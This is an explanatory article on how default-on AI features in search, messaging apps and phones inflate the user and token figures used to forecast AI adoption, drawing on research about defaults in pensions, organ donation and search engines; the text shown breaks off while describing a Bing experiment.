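# How default-on AI features distort the adoption figures used to forecast AI's spread

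## Default-on AI and the figures used to track adoption

AI adoption figures estimate how many people or firms use AI, and they feed into forecasts of how far the technology will spread and what it will earn. Published figures can count someone as an AI user whether they sought out AI or were shown it while doing something else. Someone who wants help from ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, opens its website or app and types a request. But people who search Google for web pages often also get an AI Overview, a short answer above the results that a language model has written from material on the web. Adoption figures have become harder to interpret as software companies have added AI to products that billions of people already had.

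A default-on feature is one that is active unless the user turns it off, or that can't be turned off at all, as with Google's AI Overviews. According to Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, Google's systems decide when an Overview appears, and a user who wants only links has to pick a "Web" filter after each search. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) contrast Overviews with chatbots, which people choose to use, and add that many readers of an Overview may not realise a machine wrote it.

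AI Overviews are also embedded AI, meaning AI inside another product, such as a search engine, a messaging app or a word processor, rather than a chatbot that people visit on purpose. Embedded AI need not be default-on, since a program can include an AI feature that stays off until someone enables it. The boundary between default-on and chosen use can also shift. Google long offered AI Mode, a conversational form of search, alongside its automatic Overviews. In July 2026 Alphabet's chief executive told investors that the company had combined the two into "one seamless Search experience" (Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*), which makes it harder for outsiders to distinguish AI use that people choose from AI output that appears automatically.

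### From exposure to valued use

A person can stop at any of five stages with an AI feature: being exposed to it, noticing it, interacting with it once, using it repeatedly, and valuing it enough that they would miss it or pay for it.

Exposure means being shown an AI output or button without asking for it. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used browsing records that 900 American adults had agreed to share. In March 2025, 58% of them ran at least one Google search that produced an AI summary, but only 18% of all their searches produced one. Both shares are approximate because Pew re-ran the searches some weeks later to check for summaries. The share of people who see a feature at least once in a month will usually be much higher than the share of searches that show it.

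Company policy can raise exposure to AI very quickly. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026), which ran 24,000 queries in 243 countries, found that AI Overviews expanded from 7 countries in 2024 to 229 in 2025. That expansion would have looked the same whether or not demand for AI answers had changed.

Survey figures for AI search answers depend on whether people notice and recognise them. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* is based on a survey of about 2,000 people in each of six countries. Of those surveyed, 54% said they had seen an AI-generated search answer in the past week, and 19% did not know. In France, 29% said they had seen one, although as far as the researchers knew, Google had not launched AI Overviews there. Some of those respondents may have used another search engine, and others may have mistaken an ordinary result for an AI one.

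The next measure is a single interaction, such as a click, a tap or a typed question, which can happen by mistake. Meta has put its assistant, Meta AI, inside WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram, and claims it has a billion monthly users. In *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025), the research group Epoch AI could not establish how many of those users had adopted the assistant deliberately and how many had triggered it once by accident.

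Interaction is also a poor measure of use for a feature that people use by reading it. Pew found that people clicked a link inside an AI summary on 1% of visits to pages that had one. They ended their browsing session on 26% of those pages, compared with 16% of pages without a summary. Part of that gap may come from the kinds of search that trigger summaries, but some of these people presumably read the answer and left satisfied, and a click count would treat them as merely exposed to the summary.

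Repeated use is better evidence of adoption, though how much better depends on the interval. The technology analyst Evans, in *AI metrics*, calls weekly users "a pretty weak metric", arguing that something a person uses once a week is not changing their life. By the same reasoning, monthly users are an even weaker metric.

The last stage is use that the person would miss if it went away, or would pay for. Payment is the visible sign of this stage, but it is a strict measure. By Epoch AI's figures, ChatGPT had 35 million consumer subscribers in July 2025 and nearly 800 million weekly users by August, so about one user in twenty paid. Many of the others would surely have objected to losing ChatGPT.

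### What each kind of data records

No single source covers all five stages. Companies and researchers rely heavily on telemetry, which is usage data that software or devices collect automatically. Companies use this data to count monthly or weekly active users, the people or accounts that triggered a company-defined event at least once in the period. The event may be a typed question or something much more minor.

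| Kind of data | What it records | Stages it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company user counts | People or accounts that triggered a chosen event | Exposure or one interaction, depending on the event | Whether anyone noticed, or would care if the feature went |
| Device logs | Visits to AI websites and use of AI apps | One interaction, repeated use | Usually, AI inside other software |
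| Web traffic | Visits to an AI company's site | One interaction, repeated use | Phone apps and embedded AI |
| Surveys of people | What respondents noticed and remember | Noticing and every later stage, if the questions reach that far | Use that people did not recognise as AI |
| Surveys of firms | One respondent's account of a whole organisation | Some interaction somewhere in the firm | How many staff use AI, and how much |
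| Spending | Payments to AI suppliers | The buyer's willingness to pay | Free tools, AI bundled into other software, idle subscriptions |

Even device logs, which seem the most objective of these, depend on choices about what to count. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) defines AI diffusion as the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. Microsoft estimates this share from its own telemetry, adjusting for differences in device market share, internet access and population. The data are narrower than the definition suggests. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026), which republishes the series, notes that it covers only selected AI websites and apps and omits AI features inside other software.

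Workplace system logs also gain entries when a software agent calls an AI service overnight, even though nobody has used the service. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026) acknowledges that it treats each interaction it counts as started by a human.

Web traffic can be a misleading measure of how fast AI use is growing, as well as of how much AI is used. Epoch AI noted that visits to ChatGPT's website grew about 1.5-fold in the year to November 2025, while its weekly users roughly tripled over a similar period. People had probably moved to the phone app, which the traffic data did not cover.

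Estimates for firms vary more widely. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares three. Nearly nine in ten respondents to a survey by the consultancy McKinsey said their organisations regularly used AI. In September 2026, 55.9% of American businesses using the spending platform Ramp paid for an AI product. In the US Census Bureau's representative survey, 19.8% of businesses were using AI in the spring. Much of the gap reflects who was in each sample, since more than a third of McKinsey's respondents worked at organisations with revenue above $1 billion, whereas most American businesses are small.

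Survey wording also affects adoption figures. In November 2025 the Census Bureau began asking whether firms used AI in any business function, rather than only in producing goods or services. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the measured rate rose from about 10% to about 18%, with no corresponding jump in firms' actual use of AI.

### Deliberate and default-induced use

Suppose the maker of an email program adds a button that summarises long messages and switches it on for 1,000 employees of a company. Over a month, 300 of them press it. If the button had been off, 100 of those 300 would have found the setting and enabled it. Use by people who would seek out or switch on a feature if it were off is deliberate use. The other 200 employees' interactions are real but happened only because the feature was already on, which makes them default-induced use.

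The 200 are real users. They read summaries, some saved time, and a few may come to depend on the button and complain if it were removed. Some would have wanted it from the start had they known it existed. But their presses are poor evidence of demand. If a rival firm took 300 in 1,000 as the market for email summaries and launched an app that people had to find and install, it would get fewer users than it expected.

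The log records every press the same way, so the company cannot use it to tell the groups apart. It could learn more by changing how it offers the feature. It could require an active choice, where each employee must pick "on" or "off" and neither is preselected. It could also create a holdout group by withholding the feature from randomly chosen users, or leaving it off for them, and comparing them with everyone else. If the holdouts can enable the button themselves, the share who do so directly measures deliberate use.

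Outsiders rarely have such experiments, so they must look for indirect signs of default-induced use, such as the ages of users. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 47% of people aged 18 to 24 had used ChatGPT in the past week, against 9% of those aged 55 and over. Microsoft Copilot and Meta AI showed no real age gap, probably because both are built into products that people of all ages already use. Who uses an assistant seems to depend more on where the company puts it than on people's interest in AI. The survey's headline figure, that 34% of people used a standalone AI tool weekly, included Copilot and Meta AI, so even that figure probably contains some default-induced use.

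Trust may be another sign of whether people use AI by choice. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that, across markets, trust in chatbots as a news source closely tracked their use for news, while the link was much looser for social media. Its explanation is that people go to chatbots deliberately, but run into news on social media while there for something else. If the same holds for AI that appears without being requested, exposure could keep rising among people who have a low opinion of it.

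### Diffusion curves and who relies on the figures

Diffusion forecasters estimate how many people will use a technology, and when. Their basic tool is the diffusion curve, which shows the share of a population using the technology over time. The curve is usually S-shaped. It rises slowly while only enthusiasts are interested, then steeply as the technology gets cheaper and people copy one another, and it flattens once most people who will ever want the technology have it. The share at which it levels off is called the ceiling, and it can be far below 100%.

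An early forecaster sees only the lower part of the S-curve and has to infer the rest, often by comparison with older technologies. In Epoch AI's late-2025 poll, about 34% of American voters aged 65 and over had used an AI service in the past week, roughly the share of that age group that was online in 2007. Evans urges caution with such parallels. Earlier technologies required people to buy a computer or a phone, whereas a chatbot only requires them to visit a website or open an app, and a default-on feature doesn't require even that.

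When a company switches a feature on for everyone, the share of "users" may also jump within weeks. Anyone who mistakes that jump for the steep middle of an S-curve will expect more growth to follow, even though the company has no one left to switch the feature on for.

Economists use the same figures to estimate how AI affects output per worker. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), co-written by staff of the Bank of England, the Bundesbank and the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. It found that 69% of firms used AI. The executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. An estimate that assumed all 69% gained as much as a heavy user would greatly overstate AI's effect.

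In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart of the Census series in which AI use among large companies appeared to be falling, at around 12%. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, updated the chart. Under the newer, broader question, the figure for companies with 250 or more employees was about 30% by February 2026 and 40.7% by early October. The two series are not comparable, but the rise within the newer one does not support the idea that large companies are using AI less.

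Governments want early warning of effects on jobs. The Census Bureau has asked firms whether AI changed their total employment, and Tabarrok reports that 95.7% said no in the winter of 2025–26. How reassuring this is depends partly on whether the firms that reported using AI had reorganised work around it or only had a few staff trying a chatbot.

### Two opposite errors

Readers can mistake exposure for demand in these figures. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* reports more than 2.5 billion monthly active users for AI Overviews. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's separate chatbot, the Gemini app, passed 1 billion in October 2026. Both totals count monthly active users, but they don't show that people want Overviews two and a half times as much as the app. Using the larger number to forecast subscriptions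 would mean treating people who had only searched the web as willing to pay.

The opposite error is to miss embedded use that people do not report. A bookkeeper whose accounting software sorts invoices with a language model may truthfully tell a pollster that they never use AI. Spending data can miss embedded use too. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) cautions that Ramp's index, which the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis now carries in its public database, does not reflect free tools or AI features built into other software.

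Surveys that miss embedded use can make a growing technology look as if it has stopped spreading. In polling that Epoch AI cites, the share of American voters who said they used AI tools at least once or twice a week rose only slightly between June and November 2025, from 36.5% to 38.9%. Adoption may have been leveling off, or new use may have been occurring inside search and messaging, where respondents did not think of it as using an AI tool. Evans suspects that if language models end up mostly inside other products, counting their users will make as little sense as asking how many times a day someone uses a database.

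Forecasters can undercount AI users if they exclude every product with embedded AI to avoid counting people who merely scrolled past an AI answer. This would also exclude a bookkeeper who uses AI built into other software, and who may rely on it at work more than someone who opens ChatGPT once a week relies on AI.

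## Finding out what a published user figure counts

Companies seldom publish a definition alongside a user total. They usually announce a round number in a speech or on a call with investors, and news outlets pass it on as "users". An outsider can still work out much of what the company counted by asking six questions about every figure:

1. What does someone have to do to become a user? It might be seeing an answer, tapping a button, typing a request or setting up an account.
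2. Over what period does the company count? Daily, weekly and monthly totals for the same product can be far apart, and a cumulative total can never fall.
3. Does the company count people only once if they use the feature in several apps or on several devices?
4. Was the feature on by default?
5. Can people turn it off, and how hard is the setting to find?
6. What changed in the product just before the figure rose?

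The first thing to find out is which event a user figure counts, because the company controls that event. Evans recalls that early website owners boasted of "hits", which were file transfers from their servers. A site that added buttons to its navigation bar had more image files to send, so its hits went up even if nobody new visited. A company that adds places to open its AI assistant can raise its monthly user count in much the same way.

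The counting period matters especially for default-on features, because exposure builds up without any decision by the user. Suppose someone searches Google five times a week, and each search has an 18% chance of producing an AI Overview, roughly the share Pew Research Center found in March 2025. If the searches are independent, the chance of seeing at least one Overview in a week is 1 − 0.82^5, or 63%. Over four weeks and 20 searches, it is 1 − 0.82^20, or 98%. Real searches cluster by topic and some people hardly search, so the real percentages are lower. But a monthly count will still include many people whom a weekly count would miss.

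A single user total can count the same person more than once. DataReportal's *Digital 2026*, a review of global AI use, draws on the web analytics firm Similarweb, which counts the "device identities" that visit ChatGPT's website. A person with one laptop at work and another at home may count as two users. Readers can also double count by adding totals. Google reports 2.5 billion monthly users for AI Overviews and 1 billion each for AI Mode and the Gemini app. The number of people who use at least one of the three could be from 2.5 to 4.5 billion, depending on how much the groups overlap.

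### AI Overviews and AI Mode

Pichai (2026), in *I/O 2026*, announced the totals for AI Overviews and AI Mode in May 2026 without saying what counted as an active user. For AI Overviews, Google most likely counts anyone who had one appear on their results page, since most people only read it or scroll past it. DataReportal likewise describes Google's earlier total of 2 billion as people who "see" AI Overviews each month.

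Searchers can't switch Overviews off. The control Google announced in 2026 is for website owners, and lets them keep their pages out of Google's AI search features. Google is testing it first with some sites in the UK. Searchers can still get Overviews written from other sites' pages, so the control should barely affect the number of users.

Much of the growth in AI Overviews' user total seems to come from Google offering the feature in more countries. According to Digiday's *Google’s AI Overviews reach over 2 billion monthly users*, the total rose from 1.5 billion to over 2 billion in a single quarter of 2025, while Google was expanding the feature around the world. Google did not report another half-billion until May 2026. The totals are too rounded to show exactly when growth slowed, but it would slow like this if most of it had come from new countries and Google had few left to add.

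Google cites search volume as part of its evidence that people want Overviews. Pichai told investors in July 2025 that Overviews were driving over 10% more queries of the types that show them. People may be searching more because they like the answers, or because they are rephrasing questions that an Overview failed to answer. Only an experiment that withholds Overviews from some people could show which explanation matters more. Evans notes that Google itself used to want people to leave its site quickly. He finds chatbot use just as hard to interpret, since a person who asks one question and stops may have received the right answer, believed a wrong one or given up.

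AI Mode's total was once better evidence of interest, because people had to open AI Mode themselves. But Google expanded it globally in October 2025, so part of its climb to 1 billion probably came from new countries. The total became harder to interpret when Google merged AI Mode with AI Overviews in July 2026. By November, *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (Haynes, 2026) was describing AI Mode, AI Overviews and traditional Search as becoming one product. If Google now counts a follow-up question typed beneath an Overview as use of AI Mode, the AI Mode total will rise without anyone choosing a separate product. A forecaster should treat AI Mode figures from before and after the merger as two different series.

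Google has been more exact about smaller features. Pichai reported that in June 2026 more than 140 million users "engaged with" Ask YouTube, which answers questions about videos, on the page where people watch them. That statement specifies the month and place and implies that users did something, although Pichai still didn't define engagement.

### The Gemini app and AI on phones

The Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in August 2026, according to Google's *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026). Alphabet repeated the total in its October results. Rijo points out that the earnings release gave it as one billion users, and that only the accompanying presentation specified monthly active users. Rijo also calculates that the app gained about 50 million users between July and October. The true gain could be larger, because "1B+" is a minimum that the app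 had already passed in August.

More than 100 million of the app's active users were on Apple's iOS, where people must download Gemini to use it. That leaves up to 900 million who used it only on Android phones, on computers or through the website. Some of them will also have sought it out, but on Android phones Gemini has been replacing Google Assistant, the older voice assistant people used to set timers or call a friend. Google announced in March 2025 that it would move phone users from Assistant to Gemini, and in December 2025 it extended the changeover into 2026.

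After the switch from Google Assistant to Gemini, people who say "Hey Google" or hold down a button reach Gemini through a habit they formed before it existed. Google hasn't said whether someone who only sets a timer this way counts as a user of the Gemini app. It reports that 63% of the app's users now talk to it. Many of them could be former Assistant users, but they could also be people who enjoy long spoken conversations with a chatbot.

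Outside estimates can serve as a rough check on published figures. For August 2025, DataReportal gives Similarweb's estimates of 70 million monthly users for Gemini's mobile app and 122 million visitors to its website, or at most 192 million people if nobody used both. Google reported 400 million monthly users in May 2025 and 650 million for the third quarter, so Similarweb's total is less than half of even the lower figure. The totals for ChatGPT are closer. Similarweb estimated 557 million app users and 489 million website visitors, compared with about 1 billion monthly users, a total DataReportal derived from OpenAI's weekly figure. Depending on how many people used both the app and the site, Similarweb's estimates account for between just over half of ChatGPT's users and all of them.

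If Similarweb missed the same share of each chatbot's users, the two chatbots should show similar gaps. The larger gap for Gemini suggests that Google also counts use outside the app and the website, and the phone assistant is a likely source. But Similarweb's methods may work worse for Gemini for some other reason, so the gap doesn't prove that Google counts this use or show how much of it there is.

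There is good evidence that deliberate use of Gemini has grown too. Epoch AI reports that Gemini's users averaged about 11 minutes a day in the app in November 2025, up roughly 120% since March. Former Assistant users are unlikely to account for that increase, since setting a timer takes only a few seconds. Rijo cites estimates from Comscore, an audience measurement firm, that Gemini received 30% of the requests Americans typed or spoke to seven assistants in June 2026, up from 17% in January. Comscore didn't disclose how many people it had tracked.

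Pichai said in July 2026 that the app's daily users had tripled in a year. Its monthly users had a little more than doubled between May 2025 and May 2026, so the share of monthly users who open it on a given day has probably gone up. But Google gave no daily total, so the share could have risen from 6% to 8% or from 30% to 40%, and a forecaster would treat those two cases very differently.

Other phone makers' figures may not show whether anyone has used the AI. In January 2026 Samsung's co-chief executive, T. M. Roh, told Reuters that the company had brought its Galaxy AI features to about 400 million phones and tablets and planned to reach 800 million that year. Those are devices that can run the features, whether or not their owners have ever used them. Evans describes similar confusion when smartphones were new, with people mixing up the number sold, the number still in use and how much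 their owners used them. Google often quoted "cumulative activations" of Android.

In January 2025, Apple released a software update that began automatically turning on Apple Intelligence, its set of writing, image and notification features, on compatible iPhones. Owners can switch it off in the phone's settings. Estimating its users from the number of compatible iPhones would measure Apple's sales of new phones rather than use of the features. Counting phones with the setting on would be little better, since that would include everyone who had never looked at the setting.

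### How Meta AI gains a user

Meta AI had 500 million monthly users in October 2024, according to Fortune (2024), and Meta claimed 1 billion in May 2025. Between those dates, Meta introduced the assistant in much of Europe. In October 2025, Meta told investors that the assistant had more than a billion "monthly actives", according to a summary by the financial site TipRanks.

By the following summer, Meta was stressing a different measure. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said that the number of people interacting with the assistant each day had risen 60% since Meta rebuilt it and added a new model, Muse Spark. A daily count is stricter than a monthly one, and "interacting" excludes people who only saw the button. But Zuckerberg gave no starting number in those remarks, so the rise could have been from 50 million to 80 million,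 for example, or from 300 million to 480 million.

Zuckerberg also said that people use Meta AI more in WhatsApp than anywhere else. WhatsApp shows a Meta AI button near the list of chats, and people can also ask the assistant questions from the search bar. Suppose someone types "dentist" into the search bar to find an old message about an appointment. The app shows suggested questions for Meta AI along with the matching chats, and the person taps one of the questions by mistake, which sends it to the assistant. If Meta counts anyone who sends Meta AI a message, this person is now a monthly user, even if they close the answer at once.

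The Brazilian technology blog Manual do Usuário suspects that many people trigger Meta AI by accident, through search results, by tapping its button or by typing @ to tag someone in a group. Meta hasn't disclosed which of these actions it counts. BBC News reported in April 2025 that WhatsApp users could ignore the button but not remove it. DataReportal left Meta AI inside Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram out of its count of AI users because it considers such use "indistinguishable" from ordinary searching in those apps.

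Even rare accidents could produce a very large monthly total. In October 2025 about 3.5 billion people used at least one of Meta's apps each day. Suppose they were the same people every day, and each had a chance q of opening the assistant by mistake on a given day. The share who did so at least once in 30 days would be 1 − (1 − q)^30. That share would reach 29%, or 1 billion people, if q were only 1.1%, which is about one slip per person every 90 days. Many millions of people surely use Meta AI on purpose, but we can't tell how many from a monthly total.

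Epoch AI doubted Meta AI's user total because it was unsure how much of it came from "accidental one-time triggers", and because Meta AI lagged far behind ChatGPT and Gemini in its poll of Americans. Epoch AI adds that the poll can't settle the matter, because Meta is strongest in countries where most people use WhatsApp, and most Americans don't.

Retention, the share of new users who come back after a given number of days, would help to distinguish habitual use from accidental use. A retention figure of 4.5% is circulating for Meta's AI app, but it comes from a social media post and not from a named analytics firm, so it is not reliable enough to use in a forecast. Even a sound figure for the separate app would reveal little about WhatsApp, where people encounter the assistant without installing anything. Evans also cautions that, in general, the users who remain can grow more loyal while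 their number shrinks.

Meta's newest product has a much smaller user figure with a much clearer definition. Veiga (2026), in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, reports that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, an AI agent that Meta launched in August 2026. People choose to set up an account, whereas they can encounter a default-on AI feature while searching for something else. But they can also open an account and never return, which is why social networks long ago moved from counting registered users to counting monthly and then daily ones. The total is also far below the 3.64 billion people who use Meta's apps each day, but that figure is worldwide, and Muse was only a few months old.

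### ChatGPT

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion total weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September 2026. Most people reach ChatGPT by going to its website or app, so the total should include less use caused by default-on features than any of the large figures from Google or Meta. It covers all of OpenAI's users, so it may include some people who never open ChatGPT, such as programmers who use only the company's coding tool. OpenAI didn't define a user for this total or say how it counts one person with two accounts.

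Because OpenAI counts users by the week and Google by the month, a direct comparison understates ChatGPT's lead over Gemini. DataReportal cites an estimate, based on Similarweb's data for August 2025, that ChatGPT has about 1.3 monthly users for every weekly user. If that ratio still holds, ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users correspond to roughly 1.6 billion monthly users, compared with Gemini's 1 billion. The ratio may well have changed, because a chatbot's weekly total moves closer to its monthly total as people use it more regularly.

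### The figures side by side

The table applies the questions about events, defaults and off switches to each product. It has no column for duplicates, because none of the announcements behind these totals explains how the company removes them.

| Product | Latest total | Event that makes a user | Default state | Off switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews | Over 2.5 billion monthly (May 2026) | Not disclosed; probably an Overview appearing | On | None; searchers can pick the "Web" filter after each search |
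| AI Mode | Over 1 billion monthly (May 2026) | Not disclosed | People had to open it until Google merged it with Overviews in July 2026 | Not disclosed for the merged product |
| Gemini app | Over 1 billion monthly (October 2026) | Not disclosed | Off on iPhones until the owner installs it | Delete the app |
| Gemini as Android's assistant | Not disclosed separately | Not disclosed | On, as it replaces Google Assistant | Many users could switch back during the changeover |
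| Meta AI | Over 1 billion monthly (October 2025) | Not disclosed | On inside Meta's apps | None for the WhatsApp button as of April 2025 |
| Muse | Over 10 million accounts in the US and Canada (October 2026) | Setting up an account | Off | Not needed |
| ChatGPT and OpenAI's other products | 1.2 billion weekly (September 2026) | Not disclosed | Off; people go to it | Not needed |
| Apple Intelligence | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | On for compatible iPhones since January 2025 | Yes, in settings |
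| Galaxy AI | About 400 million devices (January 2026) | None; Samsung counts devices | Varies by feature | Varies by feature |

Nearly all the entries for events are "not disclosed", and where the event is unknown, the best available guide to what a total contains is whether the feature is on by default. A forecaster who has to use a default-on total can treat it as an upper limit on the number of deliberate users, but not as a central estimate. An upper limit can still show, for instance, that a forecast of paying customers is larger than the number of people who have ever seen the product.

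### Why tokens count neither people nor demand

Some companies also publish the number of tokens their models process. A token is a unit of data that a model reads or writes, in text usually a word or part of a word. Pichai called tokens a "great proxy" for the scale at which people are adopting AI. Google's monthly total rose from 9.7 trillion tokens in May 2024 to about 480 trillion in May 2025 and over 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026.

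Evans compares such charts to reports of growing internet bandwidth in 1996. The line is certainly going up, but too many things multiply together to produce it. He imagines seeing the same chart for YouTube's bandwidth 20 years ago. A careful reader would have asked whether YouTube had more viewers, whether each viewer watched more videos, or whether the videos had become longer or sharper. For AI, the equivalent breakdown is:

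tokens = people × requests per person × tokens per request + tokens that no person requested

A service's token count can grow while its number of users stays the same, because each user can make more requests and each request can use more tokens. The Gemini app's monthly users rose from 400 million to 900 million in the year to May 2026, while daily requests rose more than sevenfold, so each user was making about three times as many requests. Requests have also come to use more tokens. If a chatbot that used to answer in 300 tokens now works through 3,000 tokens of reasoning first, one person asking one question uses about ten times as many tokens as before. Agents and video generation need far more still. More efficient models can lower the token count, so a flat count wouldn't prove that people had lost interest.

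Default-on features add to token totals. Evans observed in June 2025 that Google was showing AI Overviews to everyone, and a model has to write each Overview whether or not the searcher reads it. The token total therefore has the same flaw as the monthly user total as a measure of demand. It is arguably worse, because a person who sees 50 unwanted Overviews in a month counts once in the user total, but all 50 add to the token total.

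Other tokens come from businesses and from Google itself. In May 2026, companies and developers were processing about 19 billion tokens a minute through Google's APIs, the connections that let other software call its models. That is roughly 820 trillion a month, or about a quarter of Google's total if the total includes them. Google's own staff were using more than three trillion tokens a day in its AI tools for developers. Over a month, that is more than nine times what all of Google's products had processed monthly two years earlier.

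Dividing Google's monthly token total by the 2.5 billion monthly users of AI Overviews gives almost 1.3 million tokens per person, or about ten novels' worth of text. No ordinary searcher reads or writes nearly that much. Epoch AI had the same problem with ChatGPT, because it could not tell how much of the token total came from a small group of very heavy users.

Some token use doesn't come from user requests. Meta told investors in July 2026 that a language model now processes every public post in Instagram's main feed and every public Reel, its short videos, to help decide what to show people. Instagram has 2 billion daily users, and the model influences what many of them see. Meta doesn't include them in its user total for Meta AI. If it did, it could report another large rise in AI users even if nobody had changed what they do.

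## How much a default alone changes behaviour

How much a default increases a feature's use depends on why people keep the default and what they would have chosen if asked. Economists and psychologists have studied both questions in pensions, organ donation, web browsers and search engines.

### Why people keep a default

Changing a setting takes effort. Vasquez Duque (2025), in *The Magical Number 2 (Minus Two)*, points out that keeping a default is rational if comparing the alternatives would take more effort than the expected gain is worth. Effort mostly deters people who are nearly indifferent between the options.

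Inattention also affects people with strong preferences. Someone who would much rather have a different search engine can keep using the one that came with their laptop because they never think about the setting. Making the setting easier to change won't help them, since they never look for it.

People may also read a default as a recommendation. An employee who knows little about investing might assume that the employer picked a sensible pension fund. A default also lets people experience something they might not have tried otherwise. If they like it more than they expected, or get used to it, they may want to keep it.

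These explanations lead to different predictions about what happens when the default ends. Suppose a company switches on an AI summary button for all its users. It could later turn the button off but let users turn it back on in settings, or ask every user to choose "on" or "off".

| Why people kept the default | If the company turns the feature off | If it asks everyone to choose |
|---|---|---|
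| Effort of switching | Use falls; people return only if they value the feature more than the trouble of finding the setting | Even people who like it only slightly keep it |
| Inattention | Use falls; people who want it back return as they notice it has gone | People who never wanted it leave at once |
| Reading the default as a recommendation | Use falls; some people take the change as advice against the feature | Use falls among people who relied on the company's judgement |
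| Learning by being exposed | People who came to like it turn it back on | People who came to like it keep it |

Of the four explanations, only learning predicts that a default will increase the number of people who want the feature. If the other three explain most of a feature's use, a forecaster should expect much of that use to disappear if the default is removed.

### Pensions

Some of the best-known evidence comes from American employers that began enrolling new staff in workplace pension plans, known as 401(k)s, unless they opted out. *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage* (Akesson, Amlani and colleagues, 2026) summarises the findings: automatic enrolment substantially increased participation, but many workers stayed at the default contribution rate and in the default investments. *For Better or for Worse* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2001) used several years of records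 from three large firms to study how much workers saved as well as whether they joined. *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2001) concluded that workers stayed with the defaults partly out of inertia and partly because they took them as investment advice.

Participation can therefore rise much more than saving. Suppose 50 of 100 equally paid workers would join a savings plan on their own and each put in 6% of their wages. Automatic enrolment at 3% instead enrols 90 of the 100, and all 90 stay at 3%. The number of savers rises by 80%, but total saving falls by 10%.

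Later work by the economist Taha Choukhmane, and by Choi with other co-authors, found that automatic enrolment has smaller long-run effects than economists first thought. Early comparisons can overstate these effects because some people who have to sign up do so later. Suppose 90% of automatically enrolled workers are in the plan after a year, compared with 50% of workers who had to sign up. If another 25% of the second group sign up over the next few years, the gap shrinks from 40 percentage points to 15, even though nobody has left the plan.

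Turning an AI feature on by default could lead some people to start using it earlier than they otherwise would have. Its first-year figures would then be a poor guide to how many people will eventually use it.

### Organ donation

In 2003 the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. One group imagined moving to a state where people were not donors unless they signed up, and 42% agreed to donate. A second group imagined a state where people were donors unless they opted out, and 82% stayed donors. A third group had to choose without a default, and 79% agreed to donate. Everyone could change their answer with a click, so effort explains little of the difference.

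The third group makes it possible to split the effect of the default in two:

total effect = (share when on − share when asked) + (share when asked − share when off)

In this experiment, the share of people agreeing to donate was 40 percentage points higher when donation was on by default than when it was off. Compared with asking people to choose, having donation on by default raised the share by only 3 points. Having it off by default lowered the share by 37 points, because many people who were willing to donate did not sign up.

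If donation were an AI feature, only the 42% who said yes even when the default was off would count as deliberate users. The other 40 percentage points would be default-induced use, although nearly all of it came from people who would have agreed if asked. A company could therefore have many default-induced users who are happy with the feature. But the experiment was small and the question hypothetical, and the share of default-induced users who would have agreed if asked is very different for other defaults.

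Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries. Where people had to register as donors, the share who had done so ranged from about 4% in Denmark to 28% in the Netherlands, where the government had sent out more than 12 million letters asking people to register. In countries that presumed consent, the share ranged from 86% to almost 100%, counting everyone who had not opted out.

In *Does presuming you can take a person's organs save lives?*, Collins criticises well-known researchers for misinterpreting these results, and quotes one describing the chart as showing how many people are "willing to donate". The presumed-consent total includes people who have never heard of the register. A company would make the same mistake if it reported that everyone who had not turned off an AI feature wanted it.

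The effect on actual donations was much smaller. After adjusting for differences such as religion, education and transplant facilities, Johnson and Goldstein estimated that presumed consent raised donations from 14.1 to 16.4 per million people, about 16%. Even under presumed consent, families can object, and hospitals need the staff and equipment to carry out transplants. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), a review of the field, concludes that presumed consent is one factor among many. The more an outcome depends on things other than the setting itself, the less a forecaster should expect the default to change it.

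### The average effect and the spread around it

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants. On average, making an option the default shifted decisions towards it by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). According to Columbia Business School, this means people choose one of two options 27 percent more often when it is preselected.

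The confidence interval is for the average effect, and a single default's effect can fall far outside it. White and colleagues (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, stress that many of the pooled studies found no effect or a negative one. They also cite the analysis's I² of 98%, which means that nearly all the variation in results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance.

A rough calculation from the width of that confidence interval, giving the 58 studies equal weight, puts the standard deviation of true effects between settings at about 0.58. If the effects also followed a bell curve, 95% of them would lie between about −0.5 and 1.8, and roughly one default in eight would push people away from the option it was meant to promote. Because effects may vary this much, a forecaster can't simply subtract an average default effect from the user total for an AI feature.

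### Paying Google users to try Bing

The closest digital experiment concerns search engines. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) recruited 2,354 American desktop users in spring 2024. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded which search engine they used, from two weeks before the experiment until two months after it began. The analysis covers the 1,461 who met the study's conditions and stayed to the end, about 96% of whom used Google at the start.

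The researchers assigned Google users at random to one of four groups:

- The control group learned how to change their browser's bookmarks, which has nothing to do with search.
- The active choice group had to say whether they wanted Google or Bing, and got instructions for setting it.
- The default change group could earn $10 by making Bing their default for two days. After that, the researchers left them alone.
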